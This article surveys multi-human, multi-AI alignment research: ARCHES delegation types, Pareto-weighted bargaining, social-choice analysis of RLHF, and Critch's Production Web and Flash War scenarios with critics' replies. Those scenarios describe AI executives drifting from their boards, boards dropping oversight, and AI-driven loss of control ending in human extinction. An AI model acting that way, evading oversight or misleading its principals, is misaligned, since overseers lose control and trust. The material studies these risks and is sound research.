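# AI alignment with many humans and many AIs: what can still go wrong if aligning one AI to one person is solved

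## Where the problem comes from and what it says

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting one AI system to do what one person or organisation wants. The problem of many humans and many AIs remains even when this is achieved. Each AI system may faithfully serve its principal, the person or institution it acts for, but the systems can still affect one another in ways that produce results some or all of the principals would have rejected.

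Suppose two neighbours each think the other should pay for a $2,000 fence, and each hands the dispute to an AI assistant. The assistants find old surveys, answer every letter within a minute, and recommend filing a claim because the other side is clearly preparing one. Two months later, each neighbour has spent $1,500 on fees and surveyors, and there is still no fence. Splitting the bill would have cost them $1,000 each. Each assistant understood its instructions, pursued no purpose of its own, and at every step gave its owner the best advice available, given what the other assistant was doing.

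### How the problem got its entry

The problem has a one-line entry in a widely linked list of the ways AI could go badly wrong. Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who had long written about AI risk, posted the list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, on 21 March 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. He had spent a couple of hours writing down some twenty causes of trouble, from coding errors (such as a stray minus sign in front of an AI's goal) to a shortage of time for safety work. He hoped for a list complete enough that avoiding everything on it would remove most of the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Dai wanted to stress that dealing with nineteen of these dangers does not help much if the twentieth is enough to cause a catastrophe.

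William Saunders replied in the comments that he thought Dai had missed the danger that people solve alignment for one human and one AI but never work out how to handle it among many of each. He believed Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, had talked about this. As an example, Saunders described AIs that negotiate for people and split control of the future according to whose beliefs prove most accurate, though the people never wanted that. Dai agreed and added the danger to *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* on 13 June 2019, crediting Saunders in the entry. The reference to Critch appears only in the comments.

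Dai made three other additions that day, two of them closely related to this one. One, also suggested by Saunders, is the danger that a group with a narrow range of values, such as a religious or ideological movement, ends up controlling the AI systems and imposes its values on everyone else. The other, Dai's own, is that the economics of advanced AI might concentrate power among the humans who oversee it. Somebody wins in both of those cases, but the many-humans, many-AIs entry also covers cases like the fence, where everyone loses despite having a loyal AI.

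The list now has two authors, Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to a note dated 28 January 2020, more than seven months after the entry, Dai created the list and Kokotajlo became a co-author after offering to keep it up to date.

### What "aligned" means, and four ways to delegate

How much can still go wrong depends on what counts as solving the one-to-one case. In a later overview of AI research areas, Critch defines AI alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed at doing, what a person or institution wants. An AI that tries is intent-aligned, and one that succeeds is impact-aligned. In the fence dispute, both assistants tried, so both were intent-aligned. But they could not both have been impact-aligned, because each neighbour wanted the other to pay. When principals want incompatible things, the AIs cannot all succeed, however skilled they are, and the most anyone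 can hope for is a settlement that all the principals prefer to a fight.

People also use "alignment" for the broader aim of developing AI technology as a whole in line with human values. Critch keeps to the narrow sense and suggests a separate name, such as "civilizational alignment", for the broader aim. He says about half his motivation for writing the overview was the concern that progress on the narrow aim, usually with one person and one system in view, will not be enough to keep humanity safe. In his view, AI researchers spent years on raw capability as a stepping stone to safe and useful products, without thinking far enough ahead about the products' place in society. He thinks alignment researchers now risk treating the case of one human and one AI as the same sort of stepping stone.

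*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in June 2020, a year after Dai's entry, is the fullest statement of the problem and lays out twenty-nine directions for technical research. Critch and Krueger (2020) mostly avoid the word "alignment" once several parties have a stake, because it could mean either that each AI system serves its own user or that all the systems together serve everybody. The fence dispute involves alignment only in the first sense. They find misalignment easier to define, since nearly everyone would agree that certain outcomes, above all human extinction, are worse than the present. Otherwise they use the term "delegation", meaning that people hand a task to one or more AI systems. Their labels for kinds of delegation give the number of humans first and the number of AIs second.

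In single/single delegation, one human delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice needs a rough understanding of how Bob works, a way to tell him what she wants, and a way to stop him if he behaves erratically, such as cancelling his building pass. Much of the technical work on catastrophic AI risk up to 2020 dealt with this case.

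In single/multi delegation, one human or institution relies on several AI systems, as when a company runs a fleet of them. New problems appear even though nobody's aims conflict. A procedure that safely shuts down one system may be dangerous when it shuts down all of them at once, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not its whole staff. Whether a fleet counts as several AIs or one depends on the definition. Critch and Krueger treat programs as separate systems when each is tightly integrated internally but has only limited communication with the others.

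In multi/single delegation, one AI system serves several people, such as a committee. The members may have different goals and beliefs, and some may have more authority than others, so to work out what the committee wants, the AI may have to predict how the members would debate the matter. Shutdown also raises the question of whether everyone must consent or any one member may order it.

In multi/multi delegation, the case in Dai's entry, several principals hand tasks to several AI systems that affect one another. Critch and Krueger's example is two self-driving cars that meet on a road, each with a passenger. Each car has to give way when it should, but also serve its passenger well enough to keep them as a customer. With thousands of cars, the manufacturers also have to worry about traffic jams that no passenger asked for and no single car caused.

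"One human" in these labels can also mean an institution, which Critch and Krueger count as a single human stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one. They leave open how to tell when that holds. This matters because a board of directors that splits over what its AI should do has moved from the single/single case to the multi/single case, even if the AI hasn't changed. Counting a government as one principal also hides every disagreement among its citizens.

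### Why one-to-one does not stay one-to-one

Critch and Krueger doubt that a developer could avoid these problems for long by building one system for one client. They call their reasoning the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a team builds a powerful AI system that reliably does what the team wants. Its power gives people outside the team a strong motive to own it or share control of it. The team's members may also disagree about how to use it. They may never have settled the question, perhaps because they were unsure of succeeding or did not know how the system would work, and the stakes are now far higher than when they started. Both pressures lead to one AI system serving several people.

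Other pressures increase the number of AIs. The team can make money by copying the system and selling the copies. Rival groups that have seen what the system can do have reason to build their own, both for profit and out of intellectual curiosity. The result is many humans with many AIs, where each AI was built or bought with one client in mind.

Critch and Krueger's thesis is about incentives, which they argue will probably exist soon after the one-to-one methods do. People could still resist them. Selling copies is the hardest step to doubt, because that is how software companies make money. The thesis looks weakest for a developer whose lead is so large that it could turn outsiders away and stay ahead of every imitator, though people inside that developer could still quarrel.

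If the thesis is right, a breakthrough on the one-to-one problem could do harm. Several companies might release systems that each serve their own customers perfectly well, which would immediately create a multi/multi situation even though nobody had designed the systems with the others in mind. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on one human and one AI should help people understand the harder cases later, but early deployment may create those cases before anyone understands them. They add that developers in a race may be more willing to release a powerful system if they believe they can control it. They still call solving the one-to-one problem the first and simplest prerequisite, and think that arrangements with more humans and more AIs are very unlikely to work without it.

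Critch and Krueger set out two views of whether people would cope with the many-to-many case. On the optimistic view, people and institutions who have reliable AI systems will coordinate their use by ordinary political and social means, so nobody needs to prepare technical solutions beforehand. Such coordination has precedents. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against CFCs, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. The internet's basic protocols came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that works by "rough consensus and running code".

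The pessimistic view has its own precedents. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market suffered a "flash crash", which Critch and Krueger attribute to trading algorithms run by competing parties. In the First World War, generals used machine guns and mustard gas before they had developed tactics suited to them, and the casualties were unprecedented. Critch and Krueger also offer a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but so might pollution or attempts to seize power, and society would have little time to respond.

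These precedents conflict less than they seem to, because people had far more time to act in one than in the other. The ozone treaty took fourteen years and dealt with a harm that built up slowly, while the flash crash was over in well under an hour. The crash's speed ought to worry anyone who expects AI systems to deal with one another at machine speed, although it is a mild example, since most share prices recovered the same afternoon.

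Without picking a side, Critch and Krueger conclude that it is wise to work on multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They present this as a value judgement, not a forecast, and remark that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Society can usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but not if the release causes human extinction. That is a good argument for doing some of this work in advance, but it does not settle how much effort to divert from the one-to-one problem, which they say must also be solved.

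### Three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, addressed that question of priorities in a comment on Critch's overview. She distinguished progress in AI capability from progress on what she called atomic alignment (one AI system with one user) and social alignment (all AI systems together with society). In her view, the outcome depends on which of the three falls behind.

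In Kosoy's outcome A, atomic alignment fails to keep up with capability, so powerful AI serves no user and the future holds practically nothing that anyone values. In outcome B, atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not. Powerful AI then serves a small part of the population, which gains absolute power and abuses it, and factions may also go to war. In outcome C, both keep up and the future is good for everyone. Kosoy ranked C best and A worst, but allowed that some versions of B could be worse than A.

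She also thought the work required would depend on how many powerful AIs there are. If enormous investment produces one system that outclasses all others, whoever controls it has all the power, so either its design has to be democratic or access to it needs very robust safeguards. If AI is cheap enough for personal systems to match those of companies and states, nobody needs one AI to serve many users, but the AIs must be good at coordinating with each other. In the intermediate case, with many powerful AIs but far fewer AIs than people, she expected the free market to lead to outcome B, as companies and governments turned their capital into AI and everyone else became irrelevant.

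Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus. She thought this depended on how fast each kind of alignment would advance by default, how hard each is, whether social alignment has to wait for atomic alignment, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite. Someone who replied to her comment questioned outcome B, asking why a company or government with an aligned AI could not use it to represent its shareholders or citizens. Its writer suspected that Critch was more concerned about failures in which nobody gets what they want. Critch answered Kosoy with another essay, on how interactions among many systems could end in human extinction. In outcome A, nobody gets what they want because the AIs serve no one. The neighbours with the fence also failed to get what they wanted, although their two AIs each served somebody. Kosoy's scheme does not cover failures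 of this kind, except for the warring factions in outcome B.

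## How an AI serving people who disagree divides control among them

An AI with two principals who want different things needs a rule for deciding what to do. A common starting point is to require only that its policy be Pareto-optimal. A policy is a complete plan for how the AI will respond to anything it might observe. It is Pareto-optimal if every alternative that is better for one principal is worse for the other.

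Suppose each principal has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much that person wants it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if the principals also agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights that never change. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the AI multiplies Alice's expected utility from each action by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.4, adds the two, and takes the action with the highest total. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums as ways for an AI to combine people's preferences.

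### How the weights shift

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell dropped the assumption of shared beliefs in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). They proved that a policy for two principals is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the AI always takes the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

P₁ is the probability the first principal's original beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, given its actions. E₁ is the utility the first principal would expect from the new action, given their own beliefs and those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second principal. Each principal's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well that person predicted what the AI has observed. When the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ equals P₂, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

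The weights can shift quickly. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one gave each observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1. The weights are 9 to 1 after one observation and 81 to 1 after two. Even a slight edge adds up if the AI observes a lot. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the weights reach about 55 to 1 after a hundred observations.

The proof assumes the AI may pick at random between plans, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer Alice and Bob form a shape without dents. Every Pareto-optimal point of such a shape maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell treat the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin flip that decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or as Bob believes and only his counts. An AI planning for this imaginary world would take each observation as evidence of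 how the coin had landed. It would update the odds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, which multiplies each person's side of the odds by the probability that person's beliefs gave to the observation.

The theorem assumes an AI with a perfect memory and a fixed number of steps to take. The principals must also know each other's beliefs when they choose the policy, and still disagree. That is a strong condition, since people often change their minds when they learn that someone well informed disagrees with them. The model also leaves out anything the principals might do later to regain control.

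### A bet over a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. But they could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both prefer it to sharing, and the formula gives the same policy when their starting weights are equal. Once the robot sees a red cake, the weights are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving her the whole cake scores 27 and sharing scores 20.

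No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one third, Bob does, and in between they share it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but however the robot chooses between them, either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20.

The main defence of letting the weights move is that people who keep their own beliefs will compare a fixed-weight contract with the bet, and at least one of them will find the contract worse. If the weights are equal, both will. Critch and Russell were concerned with larger bargains than the cake example, such as two countries deciding whether to share one powerful AI system. If the terms look poor to either country, each may build its own system and race the other, which leaves less time to make the systems safe. Critch's main motive for the paper was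 to help avert such races.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The bet also produces less total utility than sharing the cake. Sharing produces 40 units, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour, all of it for one person. William Saunders had this kind of policy in mind when he gave his example, under Wei Dai's list, of AIs that divide control of the future according to how accurate people's beliefs are. Loyal AIs could arrive at this policy by accepting every deal that both sides prefer, and the predictions that decide who gets control could be about things as irrelevant as the colour of a cake.

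People might not want this bet even though the utilities already account for ordinary dislike of risk, by valuing a whole cake at only one and a half times as much as half a cake. Alice, for example, may think that a talent for guessing colours should not entitle anyone to run things. A utility function that covers only cake omits that opinion, so an AI negotiating from it would accept the bet on her behalf.

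Dai replied by citing an attack on the Pareto rule itself, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin wrote in 1997. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and habits that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin argues that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give their agreement no weight, because it has only the people's reasons to go on and those reasons conflict.

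The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, and both like the bet because Alice thinks red is likely and Bob thinks green is. They agree on the policy only because they disagree about both the facts and the goal.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turned the objection into a test. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because no single probability of red would let both Alice and Bob do better than 20. Alice needs it to be above two thirds, and Bob needs it to be below one third. The test still allows deals that share risk. In one of their examples, an inventor is 90 per cent sure her start-up will succeed but cannot afford to lose the million dollars it needs. An investor who gives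 it only a 30 per cent chance puts up the money for half the profit. The deal would still suit both of them if the investor shared her estimate.

A robot could also average its principals' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues describe an earlier result that a group can consistently average its members' probabilities as well as their utilities if it applies the Pareto rule only where their beliefs agree. If the robot weights Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally, it gives red a 50 per cent chance, so it values the bet at 15 for each of them and splits the cake.

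Mongin's objection gives an outsider, such as a regulator, good reason not to treat two signatures as proof that a bet is wise. It is less useful to someone who needs both signatures, because Alice and Bob will each still see averaging as a loss of 7 and may prefer separate robots to a shared one that refuses the bet. But as Critch and Russell acknowledge, the bet also has a practical weakness, because the contract lasts only if the loser keeps honouring it after seeing the colour of the cake.

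### How training combines preferences now

Language models already serve many people at once, so their developers have to combine those people's preferences. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators repeatedly choose the better of two answers. A second system, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what RLHF does when annotators disagree, drawing on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

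Their survey includes a proof that, under ideal conditions, RLHF follows an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks options by Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the candidate answers. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each answer any score. The standard method assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores, and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. At that point, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its real one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as their real average win rates.

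The Borda rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 annotators out of 100 rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so it averages 70 per cent and comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and note the classic complaint that the rule rewards blandness.

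The choice of candidate answers also affects the ranking. If the candidates include three near-copies of A that annotators cannot tell apart from it, A's average falls to 54 per cent, but B's falls to 52 because B is now compared with A or a copy of it four times. A then comes first, although no annotator has changed their mind. This could easily happen in practice, because language models can produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

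The Borda rule ranks A above B whenever every voter prefers A, but real reward models may not. They calculate scores from a limited set of features, so training cannot adjust each score independently. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the simplest kind of reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can put B above A even though every voter prefers A. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to two richer kinds of model, which have the same flaw at any fixed size. Because training optimizes the overall fit, the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong if that comparison contributes little to the total. For the simplest models, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that this cannot happen if the comparisons are spread evenly in every direction, but real comparisons rarely are.

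Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing views. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm this can do by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average utility available and the average utility the method delivers. If people with the strongest possible preference choose their favourite about 99 times in 100, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40 per cent of the utility they could have had. As people's choices become more reliable, RLHF's distortion grows to at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. Nash learning, an alternative, achieves that minimum by looking for a policy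 whose answers no rival policy could beat in more than half of comparisons.

Some conflicts disappear if the AI can treat people differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended Nash learning so that different groups of users can get different answers. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.28 to 1.08. This works for coffee because one person's cup takes nothing from another's, but it can't resolve a conflict in which Alice and Bob each want the whole of the same cake.

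People may also exaggerate or lie to make a shared AI favor them. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. They show that, under simplifying assumptions about people's utilities, a single model can reproduce the average effect of this random choice. However, random dictatorship ignores how strongly people hold their preferences.

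### What loyalty to a principal leaves open

A solution to single/single alignment would let developers build an AI that reliably carries out whichever of these rules they choose, but they would still have to choose the rule and the starting weights. Critch and Russell's theorem does not determine those weights. If the cake example starts with weights of 99 to 1 in Alice's favour, they are still 11 to 1 after the robot sees a green cake, so she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. That policy is Pareto-optimal, because giving Bob any cake would leave less for Alice.

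Someone also has to decide who counts as a principal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system that operates openly and performs almost perfectly can still be misaligned if it serves one group at another's expense. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected are least able to correct the system's behaviour.

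One proposal is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so nobody has to identify the right values first. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but argues that somebody must then define a fair process. A developer who hires the annotators and selects the answers they compare has already made part of that decision, perhaps without noticing. In the example with three answers, including three extra copies of A changed the winner.

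## How competition between aligned systems could harm everyone they serve

If Alice and Bob each had their own AI, they wouldn't have to choose a rule for a shared one. But the neighbours with the fence each had their own AI, and both ended up poorer. Andrew Critch thinks competition could also make whole economies poorer, and that it could lead to human extinction without any one person or AI system causing it.

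### Processes that run whoever carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories set in a multipolar world, where several powerful actors have AI and none is dominant. Each story involves a RAAP, his term for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the path, and the person in front keeps changing. Critch notes that talking the whole group out of the restaurant can be easier than talking one member out of it. He thinks some dangerous processes are similar, so aligning or shutting down one AI system may achieve less than changing the incentives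 that all the systems face.

A robust process usually has some feedback that keeps it on course. Critch argues that in an economy, competition provides this feedback by shifting business from slower producers to faster ones. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. For example, he supports a proposal for regulators to compete to find the best ways of controlling AI risks.

### The Production Web

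In Critch's main story, rival technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and office relationships, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Firms that don't automate lose ground to those that do, so they feel strong pressure to follow.

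The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading mainly with each other. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from firms outside it. Software and robots replace the workers, who get generous retirement packages. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer follow the payment records. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers in court.

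Critch added a step in the comments to explain how the boards lose control. At first, each AI chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The boards come to think these meetings slow the business down and tell their AIs to act without consulting them. By the time people are sure that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

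Critch then changes the order of events. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom until stricter countries give way. A faster version starts with automated bargaining software and reaches self-multiplying factories early in its second year. People die out in every version. Critch wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement illustrates what he means by robustness but is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

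In a companion story, Flash War, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other in response to any attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone, whether the machines retaliate by themselves or people retaliate because of a false report.

### Why each board drops its check-ins

The decisive step in the Production Web comes when the boards decide to give up their meetings. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for how well a board does by its own standards, counting both profit and control over the firm.

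| | Firm B keeps check-ins | Firm B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps check-ins** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A drops check-ins** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops them, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. A does better by dropping them whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both boards therefore end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if A and B had both kept their check-ins.

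An enforceable fine of 2 points for dropping check-ins would make both boards keep them. Critch calls the failure to reach such a deal a bargaining failure, meaning that all the parties prefer another available outcome but fail to agree on it. He points to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

The trap exists only if a board values the extra speed more than the control it gives up. Some of Critch's critics doubt that a board would, and others think aligned AIs would help people escape the trap.

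### Would aligned AIs let this happen?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the AIs in the Production Web are simply misaligned. A chief-executive AI might keep its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and he sees this as a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. An aligned firm would automate and trade as efficiently as any other but still use its resources as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, he expects it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

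Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. The AI might warn its board that fewer meetings would make its decisions less faithful, but the board might tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board would choose this loss of faithfulness while wishing the others would stop. Critch also warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays 1. This is alarming if a single error can't be repaired, but much less so if the AI helps people find and correct its mistakes.

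Critch's reply plausibly explains how boards might surrender oversight. It does much less to explain why an AI that still cared what its board wanted would keep building factories while the board ran out of air, and Christiano's objection is strongest at that late stage.

Vanessa Kosoy also thought the AIs in the story were misaligned. She accepted that AIs loyal to different users could get stuck in an outcome that was worse for all of them. But she argued that people with aligned AIs could ask them to design a better way to cooperate, and that an AI that saw even a small chance of its peers becoming cooperative would have reason to become cooperative too. She thought this needed more research.

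In his 2020 overview of research areas, Critch had already called it a terrible idea to leave questions about collective decisions to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. Kosoy's plan also requires the AIs to propose a deal while the boards, or their governments, still have the power to enforce it.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, thought governments would step in. AI advisers that were merely honest would tell the leaders of the major powers that an unregulated race was about to kill them along with everyone else. Those leaders can coerce companies and are few enough to bargain with one another. Shulman compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, which is stronger than the motive to slow climate change. He acknowledged that government intervention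 could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, and that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks. Even so, he thought reasonably good one-to-one alignment would eliminate most of the danger.

Another commenter answered with a new version of Flash War, in which military AIs advise their leaders in good faith to make hair-trigger threats because they wrongly believe they are good at this kind of bargaining. The leaders believe it too, having seen the AIs outperform people at other things. Shulman replied that an AI trusted to launch nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a disaster. The commenter was less sure that leaders would check for this ability before handing over control, especially with a rival close behind. The AIs in this version are honest, but to prevent the war they would also need to know the limits of their own skill.

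### How much would caring for people cost?

Christiano also doubted that firms with no interest in human welfare would gain much of an advantage. In his example, the average party saves and reinvests 99 per cent of its resources, while another saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. He said the second party's share of the economy would have fallen by "about half" by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

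Christiano's figure overstates the loss, so his argument is a little stronger than he made it sound. If growth is proportional to saving, the second party's growth rate is 95/99 of the average. Its wealth grows about 6,900-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold, so it keeps 69 per cent of its original share. If the savings rate instead means the fraction of wealth kept each time the economy doubles, the party keeps about 58 per cent, because the economy doubles about 13.3 times and 0.95/0.99 raised to the power of 13.3 is about 0.58.

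Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger early on, while several powers were still racing to develop AI. The size of that early advantage matters because a party that grew at half the average rate would keep only 1 per cent of its share over the same period. It would still be a hundred times richer than when it started, so falling behind would not by itself starve anyone. The danger would come from richer rivals that seized or ruined what the slower party needed. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through war and insecure property rights.

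When Christiano asked where the early advantage would come from, Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group devoted to efficiency and power builds faster companies. The other culture copies those companies to keep up. The parts of each culture focused on production then cooperate better than the cultures as a whole do, because their goals are simpler and more alike.

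Christiano asked for a concrete example. American manufacturers that gave their know-how to Chinese competitors would lose out to manufacturers that sold it, so he saw no reason why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries. Critch suggested that highly automated companies might negotiate lower prices for each other when both would gain. That could happen, but the largest gap in his argument is that he does not explain why two companies would reach a deal when their governments, with equally capable AIs, could not.

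### What researchers should work on

The dispute matters for how researchers spend their time. In his 2020 overview, Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help reduce existential risk, though he called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice got 7, and work on holding people and institutions accountable for their AI systems got 8.

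Critch expected companies to use preference learning mainly to sell products and advertisements. He warned, as he had with Krueger, that progress on alignment could speed up deployment and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Research on social choice and accountability could show governments that the demands they might make of AI companies are technically possible, which makes those demands harder to dismiss. He compared AI companies with drug companies, which are not allowed to set their own safety rules for handling dangerous viruses.

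The scores do not always rise with the number of humans and AIs involved. Critch gave 8 to interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, although he classed it as work on one human and one AI. He thought institutions would find it easier to cooperate if they could see how each other's systems worked. He gave only 2 to training many AIs together, because he expected it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of machines.

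Christiano objected that alignment research has a direct benefit, because fewer systems will competently do things nobody wants if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better methods mostly bring the release date forward. Christiano thought companies trade reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case better methods also make the released product safer. He noted that the firms in the Production Web make this kind of trade when they accept less faithful AIs in return for greater capability. Critch replied that firms do have a threshold, but they only require a system to be reliable enough to give its owner an edge, which is far less reliability than humanity needs.

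Critch wanted newcomers to consider problems with many people and many AIs, but he was not asking alignment researchers to change jobs. His reason was that companies already had a commercial incentive to make their products do what customers want. Christiano doubted that this incentive would produce enough safety, because customers may be happy with a misaligned system that performs well in every audit.

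Their estimates of the danger also differed. In 2021 Critch put the chance of a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. He said both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss what could go wrong.

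### How Critch's view has changed

By October 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave humanity a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. He saw a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which could do most of the work people do, and go extinct as a result. He saw a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive that stage, then gradually hand the economy to machines and die out. In the comments on a copy titled *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he confirmed that the 35 and 50 per cent figures do not overlap.

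The comparison with 2021 is rough, because an AI could escape control without one power taking over the world. But both of his main fears had clearly grown. He now thought early loss of control was the nearer danger and no longer neglected, and he spent about a day a week on it. He put most of his effort into a healthcare company, because he wanted industries that exist to care for people to keep their economic power.

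His explanation of the gradual danger had also changed. In 2021 he described boards that all wished the race would stop. In 2024 he expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to accept machines replacing humanity, an attitude he called successionism, and to gain power as the economy moved away from human needs. Some might dislike humanity, and others might care only about their own short-term goals. Better methods for making AI obey would not help, because these people's AIs could already be perfectly obedient. This is more a conflict between people with different aims than a bargaining failure, since some people would get what they wanted.

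One commenter replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. On that view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. This objection is strong if the process takes decades, but weaker if the successionists gain most of their power before others notice.

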